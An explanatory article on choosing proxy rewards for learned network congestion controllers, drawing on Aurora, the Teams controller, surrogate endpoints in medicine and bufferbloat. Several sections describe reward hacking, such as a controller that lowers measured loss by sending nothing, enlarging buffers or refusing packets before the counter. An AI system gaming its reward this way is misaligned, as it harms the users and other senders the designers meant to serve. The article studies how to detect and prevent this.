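# Proxy rewards for learned controllers: choosing and checking a measurable stand-in for the real goal

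## Learned network controllers and the rewards that train them

A learned controller is a program that repeatedly observes a system and sets one of its inputs, using a rule learned in training rather than written by a programmer. Learned controllers can choose the picture quality of a video stream, spread jobs over servers, or decide how fast a computer sends data. Training adjusts the rule to increase a number called the reward. What the designers want, such as satisfied users, is usually hard to measure, so they write a formula for the reward that uses something easier to measure that tends to go with it, such as the share of data that arrives. This formula is called a proxy reward. How well the trained controller serves its designers depends on whether a higher proxy reward still means progress toward their goal once training starts to increase it.

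### Several senders on one link

Computers send data in packets, blocks of up to about 1,500 bytes. Packets from many senders pass over shared links, and each link has a capacity, the number of packets it can carry per second. A buffer in front of the link stores packets in memory until the link can carry them. The load on the link is the total sending rate divided by the capacity.

Suppose a link carries 300 packets per second and its buffer holds 600 packets. Sender A sends 150 packets per second and sender B sends 120, a load of 0.9, and everything arrives promptly. If B raises its rate to 250, 400 packets reach the link each second, so the queue grows by 100 packets per second and fills the buffer in six seconds. A packet joining the full queue waits two seconds, which adds to its delay (the time it takes to cross the network). From then on, the link drops 100 of every 400 packets, a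 packet loss of 25%. If both senders lose packets in proportion to their sending rates, B's throughput (packets delivered per second) rises from 120 to about 188, while A's falls from 150 to about 112, even though A's sending rate hasn't changed.

Congestion control is the task of choosing the sending rate. It is hard because senders don't have the numbers in this example. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan point out in *Contracts* that a congestion control algorithm cannot directly observe the capacity of a link or the flows (streams of packets from other senders) that compete for it. A sender has only the acknowledgements that the receiver returns for packets that arrive. From these it can work out, always after a short delay, how long packets took and how many went missing.

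For decades engineers wrote the rules by hand. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts these rules by the signal they react to. Loss-based rules such as Cubic, the default in Linux, raise the rate until packets are lost and then cut it, which tends to keep buffers full and delay high. Delay-based rules such as Vegas slow down when delay starts to rise. This keeps queues short, but noisy measurements can make them leave capacity unused. BBR, a more recent design, estimates the path's capacity and its delay when empty, and sets the rate from those estimates.

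Each of these signals can mislead. For example, a wireless link may lose packets through interference when there is no congestion. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019) ran Cubic on a link that dropped 1% of packets at random. Cubic backed off at every loss, which left much of the capacity idle. In principle, a sender can use its recent history to tell the two kinds of loss apart, because the rate of random loss stays the same whatever the sender does, while congestion loss grows with the sending rate. A fixed rule ignores this information, and Jay and colleagues proposed learning the rule from experience.

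### How Aurora learns a sending rate

Their controller, Aurora, uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a reward after each, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. One round goes like this:

1. Aurora divides time into short monitor intervals. It sets a sending rate at the start of an interval and holds it to the end.
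2. From the acknowledgements it computes three statistics. The delay gradient is the speed at which delay is rising or falling. The delay ratio is the mean delay in this interval divided by the lowest mean delay of any interval so far on the connection. The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged.
3. A neural network takes in the statistics from the last several intervals and puts out one number, *a*. If *a* is zero or more, the new rate is the old rate × (1 + 0.025*a*). If *a* is negative, the new rate is the old rate ÷ (1 − 0.025*a*).
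4. The training program computes the reward, a weighted sum that adds throughput and subtracts delay and packet loss.
5. After a batch of intervals, a training algorithm called proximal policy optimisation changes the weights inside the neural network, so that actions which led to better results than expected become more likely.

Jay and colleagues left absolute speeds and times out of the statistics in step 2 because a delay of 80 milliseconds means an empty path on one connection and a long queue on another, whereas a delay ratio of 2 means much the same on both. The small steps in step 3 damp oscillation. With *a* limited to the range from −1 to 1, the rate can rise by at most 2.5% per interval, and doubling it takes about 28 intervals.

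The training algorithm does not maximise the reward of the next interval alone. It maximises a discounted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. Aurora's γ is 0.99, so a reward 100 intervals away still counts for about 37% of its face value. Looking ahead matters because sending too fast looks harmless at first: in the example above, six seconds passed before B's higher rate cost anyone a packet. Jay and colleagues also tried γ = 0.5, which learned a reasonable policy slowly, and γ = 0, which failed to learn a useful one.

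The neural network is tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. With ten intervals of history, it takes 30 inputs and has roughly 1,500 adjustable weights. Linear models did noticeably worse, and so did a network that received only the latest interval. Two intervals of history were eventually about as good as ten.

Aurora trained in a simulator of a few hundred lines of Python, with one sender alone on each simulated link. For every link, the simulator drew a capacity between 100 and 500 packets per second (1.2 to 6 megabits per second), a delay between 50 and 500 milliseconds, a buffer of 2 to 2,981 packets and a random loss rate between 0 and 5%. These values stayed fixed during training on that link. The sender began at 30% to 150% of capacity. Mbrice and Liu (2026) rebuilt the system for a university course report, *Fair-Aurora*. They ran 1.6 million steps, in episodes of 400 monitor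 intervals, in about 20 minutes on one machine. On a link that switched between 20 and 40 megabits per second, their copy used 93.8% of the capacity and Cubic used 65.5%.

Once training ends, the weights stop changing. In use, Aurora computes its three statistics and its sending rate, but not the reward. The policy therefore cannot learn later what the reward left out.

### Where learned controllers stand in 2026

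Aurora's successors have a mixed record. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, call the field young. The newer controllers they tested kept delay fairly low and withstood random loss, but fell behind Cubic and BBR when capacity and delay both kept changing. Chen and colleagues found the reverse ranking under hostile swings in capacity, where two learned controllers lost 7% and 12% of their utilisation and four hand-written ones lost 17% to 30%. Their links had a fixed delay, which may explain part of the disagreement. Controllers that perform well on average can also do very badly in particular conditions. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, searched for such conditions and found ones where three learned controllers fell 43% to 64% short of the performance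 that hand-written rules showed to be achievable. For video streaming, *ReForge* (2026) reports that learned controllers led on familiar kinds of network but came first on only one of four unfamiliar kinds. Researchers have also tried language models as controllers, though *CCA Reimagined* (2026) lists the computation they need and their unstable decisions among the open problems. Some learned controllers do carry live traffic, including one, discussed below, that Microsoft has put into its Teams video calls.

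### Objective, reward and behaviour

What a controller is "trying to do" can mean three things, which may differ. The intended objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the formula they wrote. The behaviour is what the trained policy does on a real network. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call these the ideal, design and revealed specifications, and illustrate them with a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is to move the mug promptly without breaking anything. The design specification penalises slowness, wrong placement and coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does.

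The Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises Internet protocols, gives a fair statement of the intended objective for congestion control. Its guidance, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, edited by Duke and Fairhurst, calls for new algorithms to work efficiently and without harm on the global Internet. Aurora's reward covers much of the efficiency requirement but has no term for harm to others, since it counts only the sender's own packets. In the two-sender example, B's reward would not reflect A's lost throughput. A policy that scores well on the proxy reward but does badly on the intended objective is a case of reward hacking.

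A controller can also do poorly on something its reward explicitly penalises. Orca, a learned controller that works on top of Cubic, has a reward that penalises delay. But in tests by Mazilu and colleagues with four competing flows and medium or large buffers, it raised delay more than the other two controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Astraea, whose reward also includes delay, kept it low. The two reward formulas alone give little reason to expect this difference. Adding a delay term would not fix a controller like Orca, because the reward already has one and training has produced a policy that does poorly on it.

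### Why the objective itself is rarely the reward

The obvious way to avoid all this is to reward the intended objective directly. Designers seldom can.

A sender cannot determine whether it is taking more than its fair share, because that depends on the link's capacity and the number of competing senders, and it observes neither. A training simulator holds both values, so the reward can use them even if the policy never receives them. Astraea's reward, for example, includes fairness. But a simulator of links and packets contains no people, so it cannot measure whether people are satisfied with their calls.

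User ratings also come late, if at all. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation* (Khairy, Mittag and colleagues, 2025) describes the Teams controller, which estimates the available capacity every 60 milliseconds to set the audio and video rate. A half-hour call contains 30,000 such decisions, but the user may give only one rating, or none. The rating doesn't show which decisions deserve the credit, and a discount factor like Aurora's would shrink a reward 1,000 steps away to about 0.004% of its value. Khairy and colleagues instead trained models to predict how human raters would score the sound and picture, and used the predictions as the reward. They kept the users' own ratings for the final test, where the share of rated calls that users marked as poor fell from 1.8% to 1.6%.

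Collecting the real outcome also takes a lot of time and traffic. The Teams test took two weeks and more than 25 million calls. *Towards User-level QoE* (2025) describes a video platform that judges changes by total watch time. Its engineers ran a ten-day test on 8% of all traffic, a group with 30 million daily users, and the daily gains after the change went live were between 0.08% and 0.28%. A test of that size is reasonable for one comparison between an old system and a new one, but Mbrice and Liu's copy of Aurora used 1.6 million rewards to learn one policy.

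People disagree about the objective of congestion control, which Jay and colleagues call a topic of debate. An online game needs low delay, a large download needs throughput, and some services would take a lower rate if it were steady. In *Congestion Control Throwdown* (2017), the researchers Michael Schapira and Keith Winstein debated the field's basic tenets, some thirty years after work on the problem began. A reward formula fixes the weights given to these goals, whether or not anyone has agreed to them. Aurora's designers, for example, scaled its weights to make the policy balance throughput against delay on their particular training links.

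So designers fall back on a measurable quantity that has tracked the objective in the past. The standard warning about this is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exam marks, which normally track what students know but do so less well once the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile. For a controller, "normally" means under the base policy, which is the behaviour in place when somebody noticed that the measure tracked the objective. If Cubic was setting the rates at the time, the relationship was observed on networks running Cubic, and training replaces Cubic with a different policy.

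## Choosing what to measure

Picking whichever number tracks the objective best today is therefore a poor way to choose a proxy. A safer way is to list everyone the controller affects, the outcome each of them cares about, and what a computer can measure, and then ask the same four questions about every candidate measure.

A controller that sets the sending rate for video calls on a shared link affects the callers, everyone else whose traffic crosses the link, and the company that runs the network. The callers want to see and hear each other without freezes or awkward gaps. The others want their own calls and downloads to work, and the company wants few complaints. Medical researchers also start from the people affected. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, hold that a definitive trial should measure how patients feel, function or survive,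 or use a substitute that earlier trials have validated.

The measurable candidates for the call are packet loss, delay, throughput and a quality score for the sound and picture. For each, the designer asks:

1. Can the training program see the measure soon after the action that affected it?
2. Does the measure go with the outcome under the base policy?
3. Does changing the measure change the outcome, or do both follow from a third cause?
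4. Can the controller improve the measure in ways nobody wants?

Logs from the existing system can answer the questions about timing and correlation. They give much weaker evidence about causes and unwanted strategies, since both depend on policies that nobody has run yet. For the video call, the answers are roughly these:

| Measure | Visible soon? | Goes with call quality today? | Does changing it change call quality? | Unwanted ways to improve it |
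|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet loss | After about one round trip | Usually | Often, but slowing down does not cure random loss | Sending very little, or adding needless packets |
| Delay | After about one round trip | Usually | Yes, for time spent in buffers | Sending very little |
| Throughput | After about one round trip | Up to the rate the call needs | Up to the rate the call needs | Taking capacity from other senders |
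| Quality score | Once the receiver has decoded the video | Closely, if the score is accurate | Usually | Exploiting errors in the score, or taking capacity from other senders |

### Two kinds of packet loss

Suppose packets pass through a buffer, where congestion loss happens, and then over a noisy radio link, where random loss happens. Once any overload has filled the buffer, the share lost is

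loss = 1 − (1 − *p*) × min(1, 1/load)

where *p* is the random loss rate. With *p* at 1%, a sender loses 1% of its packets at a load of 0.5, still 1% at a load of 0.9, and 20.8% at a load of 1.25. Slowing down reduces loss only when the load is above 1. Below that, a penalty on the share of packets lost is the same at every sending rate and gives training no guidance.

The size of the buffer determines how early congestion loss appears. In the earlier example, the 600-packet buffer took six seconds to fill, and delay rose throughout. A 6-packet buffer would fill in 0.06 seconds and add at most 0.02 seconds of delay, so packets would be lost with almost no warning. Xia, Li and Jiang point out in *Loss-tolerant neural video codec aware congestion control for real time video communication* (2024) that a controller trained on a link with a deep buffer may never have encountered such losses, and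 may keep sending too fast when they first occur. In their simulated links, they vary the two causes of loss separately, with random loss between 0 and 5% and buffers of 1 to 100 packets.

Random loss can also mislead when a third factor causes both the loss and the bad calls. For example, a weak Wi-Fi signal causes more packet loss and also lowers the link's capacity. If signal strength accounts for most of the difference between good and bad calls in the logs, loss will correlate strongly with bad calls. That correlation is not evidence that a controller can improve calls by reducing loss, because changing the sending rate doesn't strengthen the signal.

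The designer must also decide whether to penalise the share of packets lost or the number lost, because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a sender transmits 100 packets per second and loses 6, mostly when bursts of other traffic fill the buffer. If it sends another 100 packets per second in the gaps between bursts and loses 1 of them, the number lost rises from 6 to 7 per second, but the share falls from 6% to 3.5%. Extra packets lower the share whenever their loss rate is below the existing one.

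The number of lost packets can also fall while the share lost rises. In the two-sender example, A loses about 38 packets per second, or 25%, once B has raised its rate to 250. If A then cuts its own rate from 150 to 50 packets per second while B climbs from 250 to 400, A loses only about 17 per second, but this is 33% of what it sends. A penalty on the count therefore favours a sender that cuts its rate. If the penalty is on the share instead, it can favour a sender that adds unnecessary packets.

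### Delay, throughput and quality scores

Changing the sending rate affects only the part of the delay caused by packets waiting in buffers. Calls between continents have high delay whatever the controller does, so a reward based on raw delay depends on distance as well as the controller's performance. A relative measure such as Aurora's delay ratio removes most of this problem.

A controller can also keep delay low by hardly using the network. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Application-Specific TCP Congestion-Control* (Xing and Shahzad, 2025) compares a controller trained to minimise delay with four others on three simulated network layouts. Cubic, one of the four, had lower delay than the trained controller on two of the layouts. But Cubic also had the lowest throughput of the five methods, and Xing and Shahzad attribute its low delay to the small amount of data it kept in the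 network. A reward based only on delay would give Cubic a high score despite its low throughput.

Throughput has the opposite weakness. In the earlier example, B gained about 68 packets per second, of which about 30 came from unused capacity and 38 came from A. B's throughput doesn't distinguish between the two. Extra throughput also doesn't help callers once a call has the rate it needs.

A quality score, such as the predicted ratings behind the Teams controller's reward, is closer to what callers care about. But its accuracy depends on the model that produces it, and training will favour any policy that benefits from the model's errors. The score also doesn't measure effects on people outside the call.

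### From correlation to cause: the CAST trial

Medicine has the best-documented case of a proxy that tracked the outcome until people intervened on the proxy. After a heart attack, people with frequent ventricular premature beats (extra beats that begin in the heart's lower chambers) are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. According to Fleming and Powers, more than 250,000 patients a year in the United States received them for this purpose before anyone had completed a trial of whether they saved lives.

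The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It recruited heart-attack survivors with at least six extra beats per hour and few or no symptoms. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how doctors first tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, on 2,309 patients and checked the effect with heart monitors. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to drug or placebo. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

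The trial's design makes it hard to blame this result on a failure to suppress the extra beats, because every patient in the comparison had already shown that a drug could suppress them. Fleming and Powers think the drugs probably did harm through effects that the count of extra beats didn't capture. However, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for extending the finding to heart conditions that the trial never studied.

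A correlation can also mislead when the measure has no effect on the outcome. Fleming and Powers give the example of pregnant women with HIV. Those with fewer CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to infect their babies, but because the amount of virus in the blood affects both the cell count and the risk of infection. In their view, a drug that raised the cell count late in pregnancy would not change the baby's risk of infection.

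### What makes a valid surrogate

Clinical researchers call a measure that replaces the outcome of interest in a trial a surrogate endpoint. The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989): a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this down into four conditions for a treatment *Z*, a surrogate *S* and a true outcome *T*:

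1. *Z* affects *T*.
2. *Z* affects *S*.
3. *T* depends on *S*.
4. Given *S*, *T* no longer depends on *Z*. In symbols, P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

For a controller, *Z* is the choice of policy, *S* is the proxy and *T* is the intended outcome. The condition that *T* no longer depends on *Z* once *S* is known is very demanding. If the proxy is packet loss, any two policies with the same packet loss must give equally good calls. Packet loss alone fails this condition because, on a link with 1% random loss, senders at loads of 0.9 and 0.09 both lose 1% of their packets, but the picture will be far worse at the lower rate.

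Researchers can seldom show that a surrogate captures the whole effect of a treatment. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) say that Prentice's criteria remain important as concepts but have not produced convincing claims. They recommend checking separately whether patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the outcome, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. The second check requires data from several randomised trials.

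A surrogate can predict the real outcome for individual patients even when a treatment's effect on the surrogate is a poor guide to its effect on the outcome. Buyse and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of 12 trials, with 11,955 patients, of drug treatment before breast cancer surgery. The surrogate was the disappearance of the tumour by the time of surgery. Patients whose tumour disappeared had less than half the hazard of relapse or death of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). Across trials, however, the effect of a treatment on the surrogate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on survival without relapse. The 3% is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0 to 25%) because there were few trials and the treatments they compared varied widely. The simplest explanation is that patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, whichever treatment they receive. Doctors may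 also have given stronger follow-up treatment to patients whose tumour remained, which would narrow the difference in survival.

Some surrogates do pass, and Fleming and Powers cite blood pressure as an example. Researchers pooled trials with 500,000 patients in total and checked each class of drug separately. A drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks less well and on heart failure poorly. So even a good surrogate is good only for particular outcomes and treatments.

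The network equivalent of a trial is a comparison between two policies. A thousand calls under Cubic show only that calls with less loss tend to be better. To learn whether reducing loss improves calls, the designer needs to compare many pairs of policies and check whether pairs that differ more in loss also differ more in call quality. With enough pairs, the designer could also estimate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain on the surrogate that justifies expecting a gain on the outcome (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). A company that tests changes every week might collect enough comparisons, but a research group training its first controller probably won't. Sharing a link can also distort the comparisons, as when ordinary A/B tests missed a real fall in congestion in the Netflix experiments of *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021).

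A team that trains on a proxy should at least record the real outcome wherever it can. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) give medical researchers the same advice in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*. They recommend this even for trials too small to detect an effect on the outcome, because the data help to validate the surrogate and may reveal harm.

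### Different applications need different measures

Whether a lost packet matters depends on what the application does with the rest. Ordinary video codecs, the programs that compress video and reconstruct it at the other end, often cannot reconstruct a frame (one still image) from incomplete data, so a few missing packets can freeze the picture. Xia and colleagues worked with GRACE, a neural-network codec trained with parts of the data missing. In one of their measurements, a frame sent at 1,810 kilobits per second with 10% of its data lost scored about 2 decibels higher on a standard image-quality scale than the same frame sent at 1,068 kilobits per second with nothing lost. For this codec, a controller that avoids all loss gives the viewer a worse picture.

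They therefore replaced the usual reward, based on throughput, delay and loss, with one based on frame quality and delay. This reward would be hard to use with an ordinary codec, which often produces no frame to score when packets are missing. The controller would then get no reward just when it had made a mistake. GRACE produces a picture even from incomplete data, so there is still a frame to score.

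In simulation, the resulting controller lost 3.5% of its packets, while GCC, a hand-written controller common in browser-based calls, lost 1.5%. A designer who judged by loss would choose GCC, but the new controller delivered 2.55 megabits per second against GCC's 1.22, and its average picture quality was more than 1.6 decibels higher. Its packet delay was somewhat higher too. On recordings of real networks, its advantage over hand-written rules was marginal. Xia and colleagues also note that each new version of the codec would need a new controller, and that a sender that tolerates loss may take most of a link and force ordinary senders to back off.

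Xing and Shahzad go further and let every application state its own objective, such as high throughput, low delay or steady delay. A server on the local network trains a separate model for each application, using the score

*S* = α × min(*C* − *g*, 0) + (1 − α) × λ(*o* − *ō*)

Here *g* is the largest gap between this application's average throughput and that of any other, and *C* is the gap the network manager will accept. The application's objective has latest value *o* and moving average *ō*, and the function λ filters out small fluctuations. The constant α sets the balance between fairness and the application's own objective. The reward is +1 if *S* is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 otherwise.

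The fairness term worked reasonably well in simulation when all the applications had the same objective, scoring from 0.88 to nearly 1 on Jain's index, where 1 means equal shares. The term requires a server that knows every application's throughput, which is practical in a household or a data centre, but senders on the open Internet have no such server.

The other term has a possible loophole, because it rewards falling delay rather than low delay. A connection with steady low delay earns 0. One whose delay jumps and then falls slowly can spend more steps below its moving average than above it, and earn more +1s than −1s. Xing and Shahzad report no such behaviour, but a designer could have found the loophole without an experiment by asking how a controller might improve the score in ways nobody wants.

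### Wrong weights, wrong concept, too narrow a scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained controllers on nine deliberately faulty rewards and sorted the ways a proxy can differ from the true reward into three kinds. Their examples come from road traffic, but each has a close counterpart in networks.

A misweighted proxy contains the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, a city might care about both travel time and carbon emissions but use a proxy that gives emissions too little weight. Or suppose the right reward for a video call is throughput in megabits per second minus 20 times the delay in seconds. One policy delivers 2 megabits per second with a delay of 0.05 seconds and scores 1. Another delivers 3 megabits per second with a delay of 0.25 seconds and scores −2. If the designer multiplies delay by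 2 instead of 20, the scores become 1.9 and 2.5, and training will favor the policy with the longer delay. The ranking flips at a weight of 5, so a rough estimate would have been good enough here if it was above 5.

An ontological mismatch means that the proxy uses the wrong quantity to represent the right concept. Pan and colleagues give the example of road congestion, which a city could define by long journey times or by low average speed. In a video call, the corresponding concept might be reliable delivery. A packet that waits two seconds in a full buffer arrives too late to be useful, but it is not included in the usual packet loss figure. Changing the weight on packet loss would not help. Xia and colleagues use a better definition for video, counting a packet as lost if it has not arrived by the time the receiver needs to decode the frame.

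A scope mismatch means that the proxy measures the right thing in too few places or over too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets. A controller's reward can cover too short a time. For example, a five-second test of B's higher rate would have recorded no loss, because the buffer was still filling. A reward can also cover too few places. If B's reward leaves out A's losses, changing the reward's weights cannot correct the omission.

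## Worked example: a sender rewarded for low packet loss

Packet loss looked like a weak proxy in the table of candidate measures. A designer can use a small queue model to see how weak it is, by calculating which sending rate a loss-based reward favours and how that rate changes when the reward gains more terms.

### A queue with room for K packets

Packets reach a link at random times. The link sends them one at a time, and each takes a random amount of time to send. The link can hold *K* packets, including the one being sent, and drops any that arrive when it is full. Queueing theorists call this the M/M/1/K model. Real Statistics' *M/M/1/K Queueing Model* notes that this queue settles into a steady state even when the load, ρ, is 1 or more, unlike a queue with unlimited room.

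The formula for loss takes three steps, which *M∕M∕1∕K Queue Analysis* works through in more detail:

1. Let πₙ be the share of time when *n* packets are present. In the steady state, the queue grows from *n* to *n* + 1 packets as often as it shrinks back. This means that πₙ₊₁ = ρπₙ, and so πₙ = ρⁿπ₀.
2. The shares for 0 to *K* packets must add up to 1, which gives π₀ = (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ^(K+1)).
3. Packets arrive at random moments, so the share of them that find the queue full equals the share of time when it is full, π_K.

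loss = (1 − ρ)ρ^K / (1 − ρ^(K+1))

At a load of exactly 1 the formula becomes 0/0, and the loss is 1/(*K* + 1).

The link delivers ρ × (1 − loss) of its capacity, as Deng (2015) explains in a lecture on the same model. Dividing the mean number of packets present by the delivery rate gives the mean time a packet spends in the queue. The table measures this in packet times, where one packet time is the average time the link needs to send a packet (10 milliseconds at 100 packets per second). For *K* = 10:

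| Load | Packets lost | Share of capacity delivered | Mean time in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost none | 10% | 1.1 packet times |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 50% | 2.0 packet times |
| 0.9 | 5.1% | 85% | 4.6 packet times |
| 1.2 | 19.3% | 97% | 6.9 packet times |

The simpler formula for congestion loss in the previous section gives no loss at a load of 0.9 and 16.7% at 1.2. The losses here differ because packets arrive at random. They sometimes come in bunches, and a bunch can fill a small buffer even when the link has capacity to spare on average.

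### Why an idle sender scores best

Suppose the controller sets the sending rate and its reward is minus the fraction of packets lost. The reward is −0.193 at a load of 1.2, −0.051 at 0.9 and −0.0005 at 0.5. Loss always rises with load, so the reward is highest when the sender sends nothing.

This proxy could easily have looked good under the base policy. If existing senders keep the load between 0.9 and 1.2, lowering it from 1.2 to 0.9 cuts loss from 19.3% to 5.1% and shortens the queue, while throughput falls by 12% of the link's capacity. A caller might well prefer that trade-off. Lowering the load further to 0.5 removes the last 5 percentage points of loss, but throughput falls by another 35% of capacity, and logs from the existing senders contain no examples of loads that low.

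Training might not bring the sending rate all the way to zero. Cutting the load from 0.5 to zero raises the reward by only 0.0005, which random variation could easily hide, so the controller might stop at any low rate. It would have time to reach a very low rate within an episode, since with Aurora's step size a sender can cut its rate to 1% of the starting value in 187 intervals, less than half of one of Mbrice and Liu's training episodes.

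The programmer also has to decide what the loss is when the sender has sent no packets, since the share of packets lost is then 0/0. If the code returns 0, a sender that sends nothing gets the top score. If it returns 1, the best policy is to send very few packets, which is hardly better for the caller.

### The same reward with a different lever

A controller might set something other than the sending rate. The reward stays the same, but the cheapest way to raise it changes.

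Suppose the controller sets the size of the buffer, and the load is 1.2. Raising *K* from 10 to 100 cuts loss from 19.3% to 16.7%, but it also raises the mean time in the queue from about 7 packet times to 95, or from 0.07 to 0.95 seconds on a link that carries 100 packets per second. Even an unlimited buffer could not bring loss below 16.7%, because a link that receives 1.2 packets for every one it can send cannot deliver a sixth of them. The controller would still enlarge the buffer, because the reward rises slightly as loss falls and does not include delay.

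A bigger buffer is a much better trade-off when the load is below 1. At a load of 0.9, going from 10 places to 100 cuts loss from 5.1% to about 0.0003%, while the mean time in the queue rises only from 4.6 to 10 packet times. An engineer who tested larger buffers on lightly loaded links would have good reason to prefer them.

In *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (1985), John Nagle considered the extreme case of a network whose switches never run out of memory, serve packets in order of arrival and discard packets that have become too old. Under overload, such a network eventually drops every packet, because the queue grows until the wait exceeds the permitted lifetime and each packet expires before it gets through.

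A controller that admits traffic can lower its measured loss even more easily, because the loss figure may leave out the packets it refuses. If packets arrive at a load of 1.2 and the controller admits only enough for a load of 0.5, the measured loss falls from 19.3% to 0.05%. But 58% of the packets users tried to send never arrive, up from 19%. A controller that chooses routes can also lower the figure by moving traffic to a link where nobody counts the losses.

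| What the controller sets | Cheapest way to lower measured loss | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Sending rate | Send almost nothing | The sender's own user |
| Buffer size | Enlarge the buffer | Everyone whose packets wait in it |
| Admission | Refuse packets before the counter | Users whose traffic never gets in |
| Route | Use a link without a counter | Other users of that link |

Ruffy, Przystupa and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Iroko*, tested controllers that manage admission by setting what share of its maximum bandwidth each computer in an emulated data centre may use. Their reward penalises queues rather than loss, but an idle network avoids either penalty. Ruffy and colleagues noted that "a network without traffic has zero queuing, after all", and added a positive term for bandwidth. The full reward sums each computer's bandwidth as a share of the maximum, then subtracts a penalty on the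 square of the queue length and another on unequal allocations.

On a network of 16 computers and 20 switches, the training algorithm with the best results still settled at a very low bandwidth. One possible reason is that the formula multiplies the queue penalty by the number of network interfaces, so the penalty grows with the network. Ruffy and colleagues say they would need longer training, repeated runs and better tuning to draw firm conclusions. But their result suggests that a throughput term is not enough if its weight is too small.

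### Bufferbloat: engineers who avoided loss

Engineers have already, on a very large scale, enlarged buffers to reduce packet loss. The result, known as bufferbloat, is buffers so large and so often full that packets spend far longer waiting in them than travelling.

Avoiding loss was once a sensible goal. In 1986 much of the Internet suffered congestion collapse, in which resent packets clogged the links and little useful traffic got through. *Bufferbloat* (Gettys and Nichols, 2011) recounts how engineers responded with new rules for senders and argued for buffers big enough to absorb bursts. Memory then became cheap, and buffers kept growing. The paper attributes this growth partly to "the misguided desire to avoid packet loss".

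They call it misguided because TCP, the protocol that carries most Internet data, relies on packet loss as the signal for senders such as Cubic to slow down. An oversized buffer delays the loss, so the sender keeps speeding up and fills the buffer. By the time the sender detects the first dropped packet, it has sent far too much data. According to Gettys and Nichols, a link with ten times too much buffering has ten times the delay and takes a hundred times as long to react to congestion.

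Gettys noticed the problem at home while copying 20 gigabytes of data to MIT. The round trip should have taken less than 10 milliseconds but took more than 1.2 seconds, and web browsing became painfully slow. When Gettys paused the copy to read email, the network recovered almost at once. This had made the fault hard to find, because stopping the copy to investigate also removed the cause. A recording of the traffic showed 500 kilobytes in transit at once. The path could hold only 2.5 kilobytes, and the usual rule for sizing buffers would have allowed 25 kilobytes.

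Larger surveys found the same thing elsewhere. Gettys and Nichols cite a 2007 study of nearly 2,000 home connections, where queues for outgoing data often exceeded 0.6 seconds on telephone lines and generally exceeded one second on cable. A 2010 study of 130,000 test sessions found severe overbuffering across every type of broadband. Most consumer speed tests missed it because they were too short to fill the buffer, which can take ten seconds.

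The comparison with a trained controller is imperfect because nobody wrote down a reward for low loss, and Gettys and Nichols give other causes, such as fixed-size buffers on links whose speed can vary a hundredfold. But the outcome matches the model. Loss stayed low for longer, delay rose by a factor of a hundred in Gettys's case, and anyone who shared the link suffered.

The main remedy is active queue management. The device that manages the buffer watches the queue and deliberately drops or marks some packets before it is full, so that senders slow down in time. The Internet Engineering Task Force strongly recommended this in *IETF Recommendations Regarding Active Queue Management* (eds. Baker and Fairhurst, 2015).

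The American provider Comcast was unusually well placed to measure the benefit of queue management because it had installed two versions of one cable modem that differed only in whether they managed the queue for outgoing data. *Improving Latency with Active Queue Management (AQM) During COVID-19* (Flickinger, Klatsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in tests on a busy connection, delays were mostly 15 to 30 milliseconds with queue management and about 250 without it. A controller that set the buffer and was rewarded for low packet loss would have an incentive to switch queue management off.

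Newer networks can use a design called L4S (Low Latency, Low Loss, and Scalable Throughput), which marks packets to warn of congestion instead of dropping them. *A DualPI2 Module for Mahimahi* (Alioua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual implementation, which starts marking when packets have waited 1 millisecond. *ISP Dual Queue Networking Deployment Observations* (Livingood, 2026) reports that Comcast had brought the design to more than ten million homes by January 2026. On busy connections, ordinary queue management had cut the 99th-percentile packet delay for incoming data from about 65 to 33 milliseconds, and the new queue cut it to about 18. Congestion causes almost no loss on such links, so a controller would learn little from a reward based on loss and much more from the marks and the delay.

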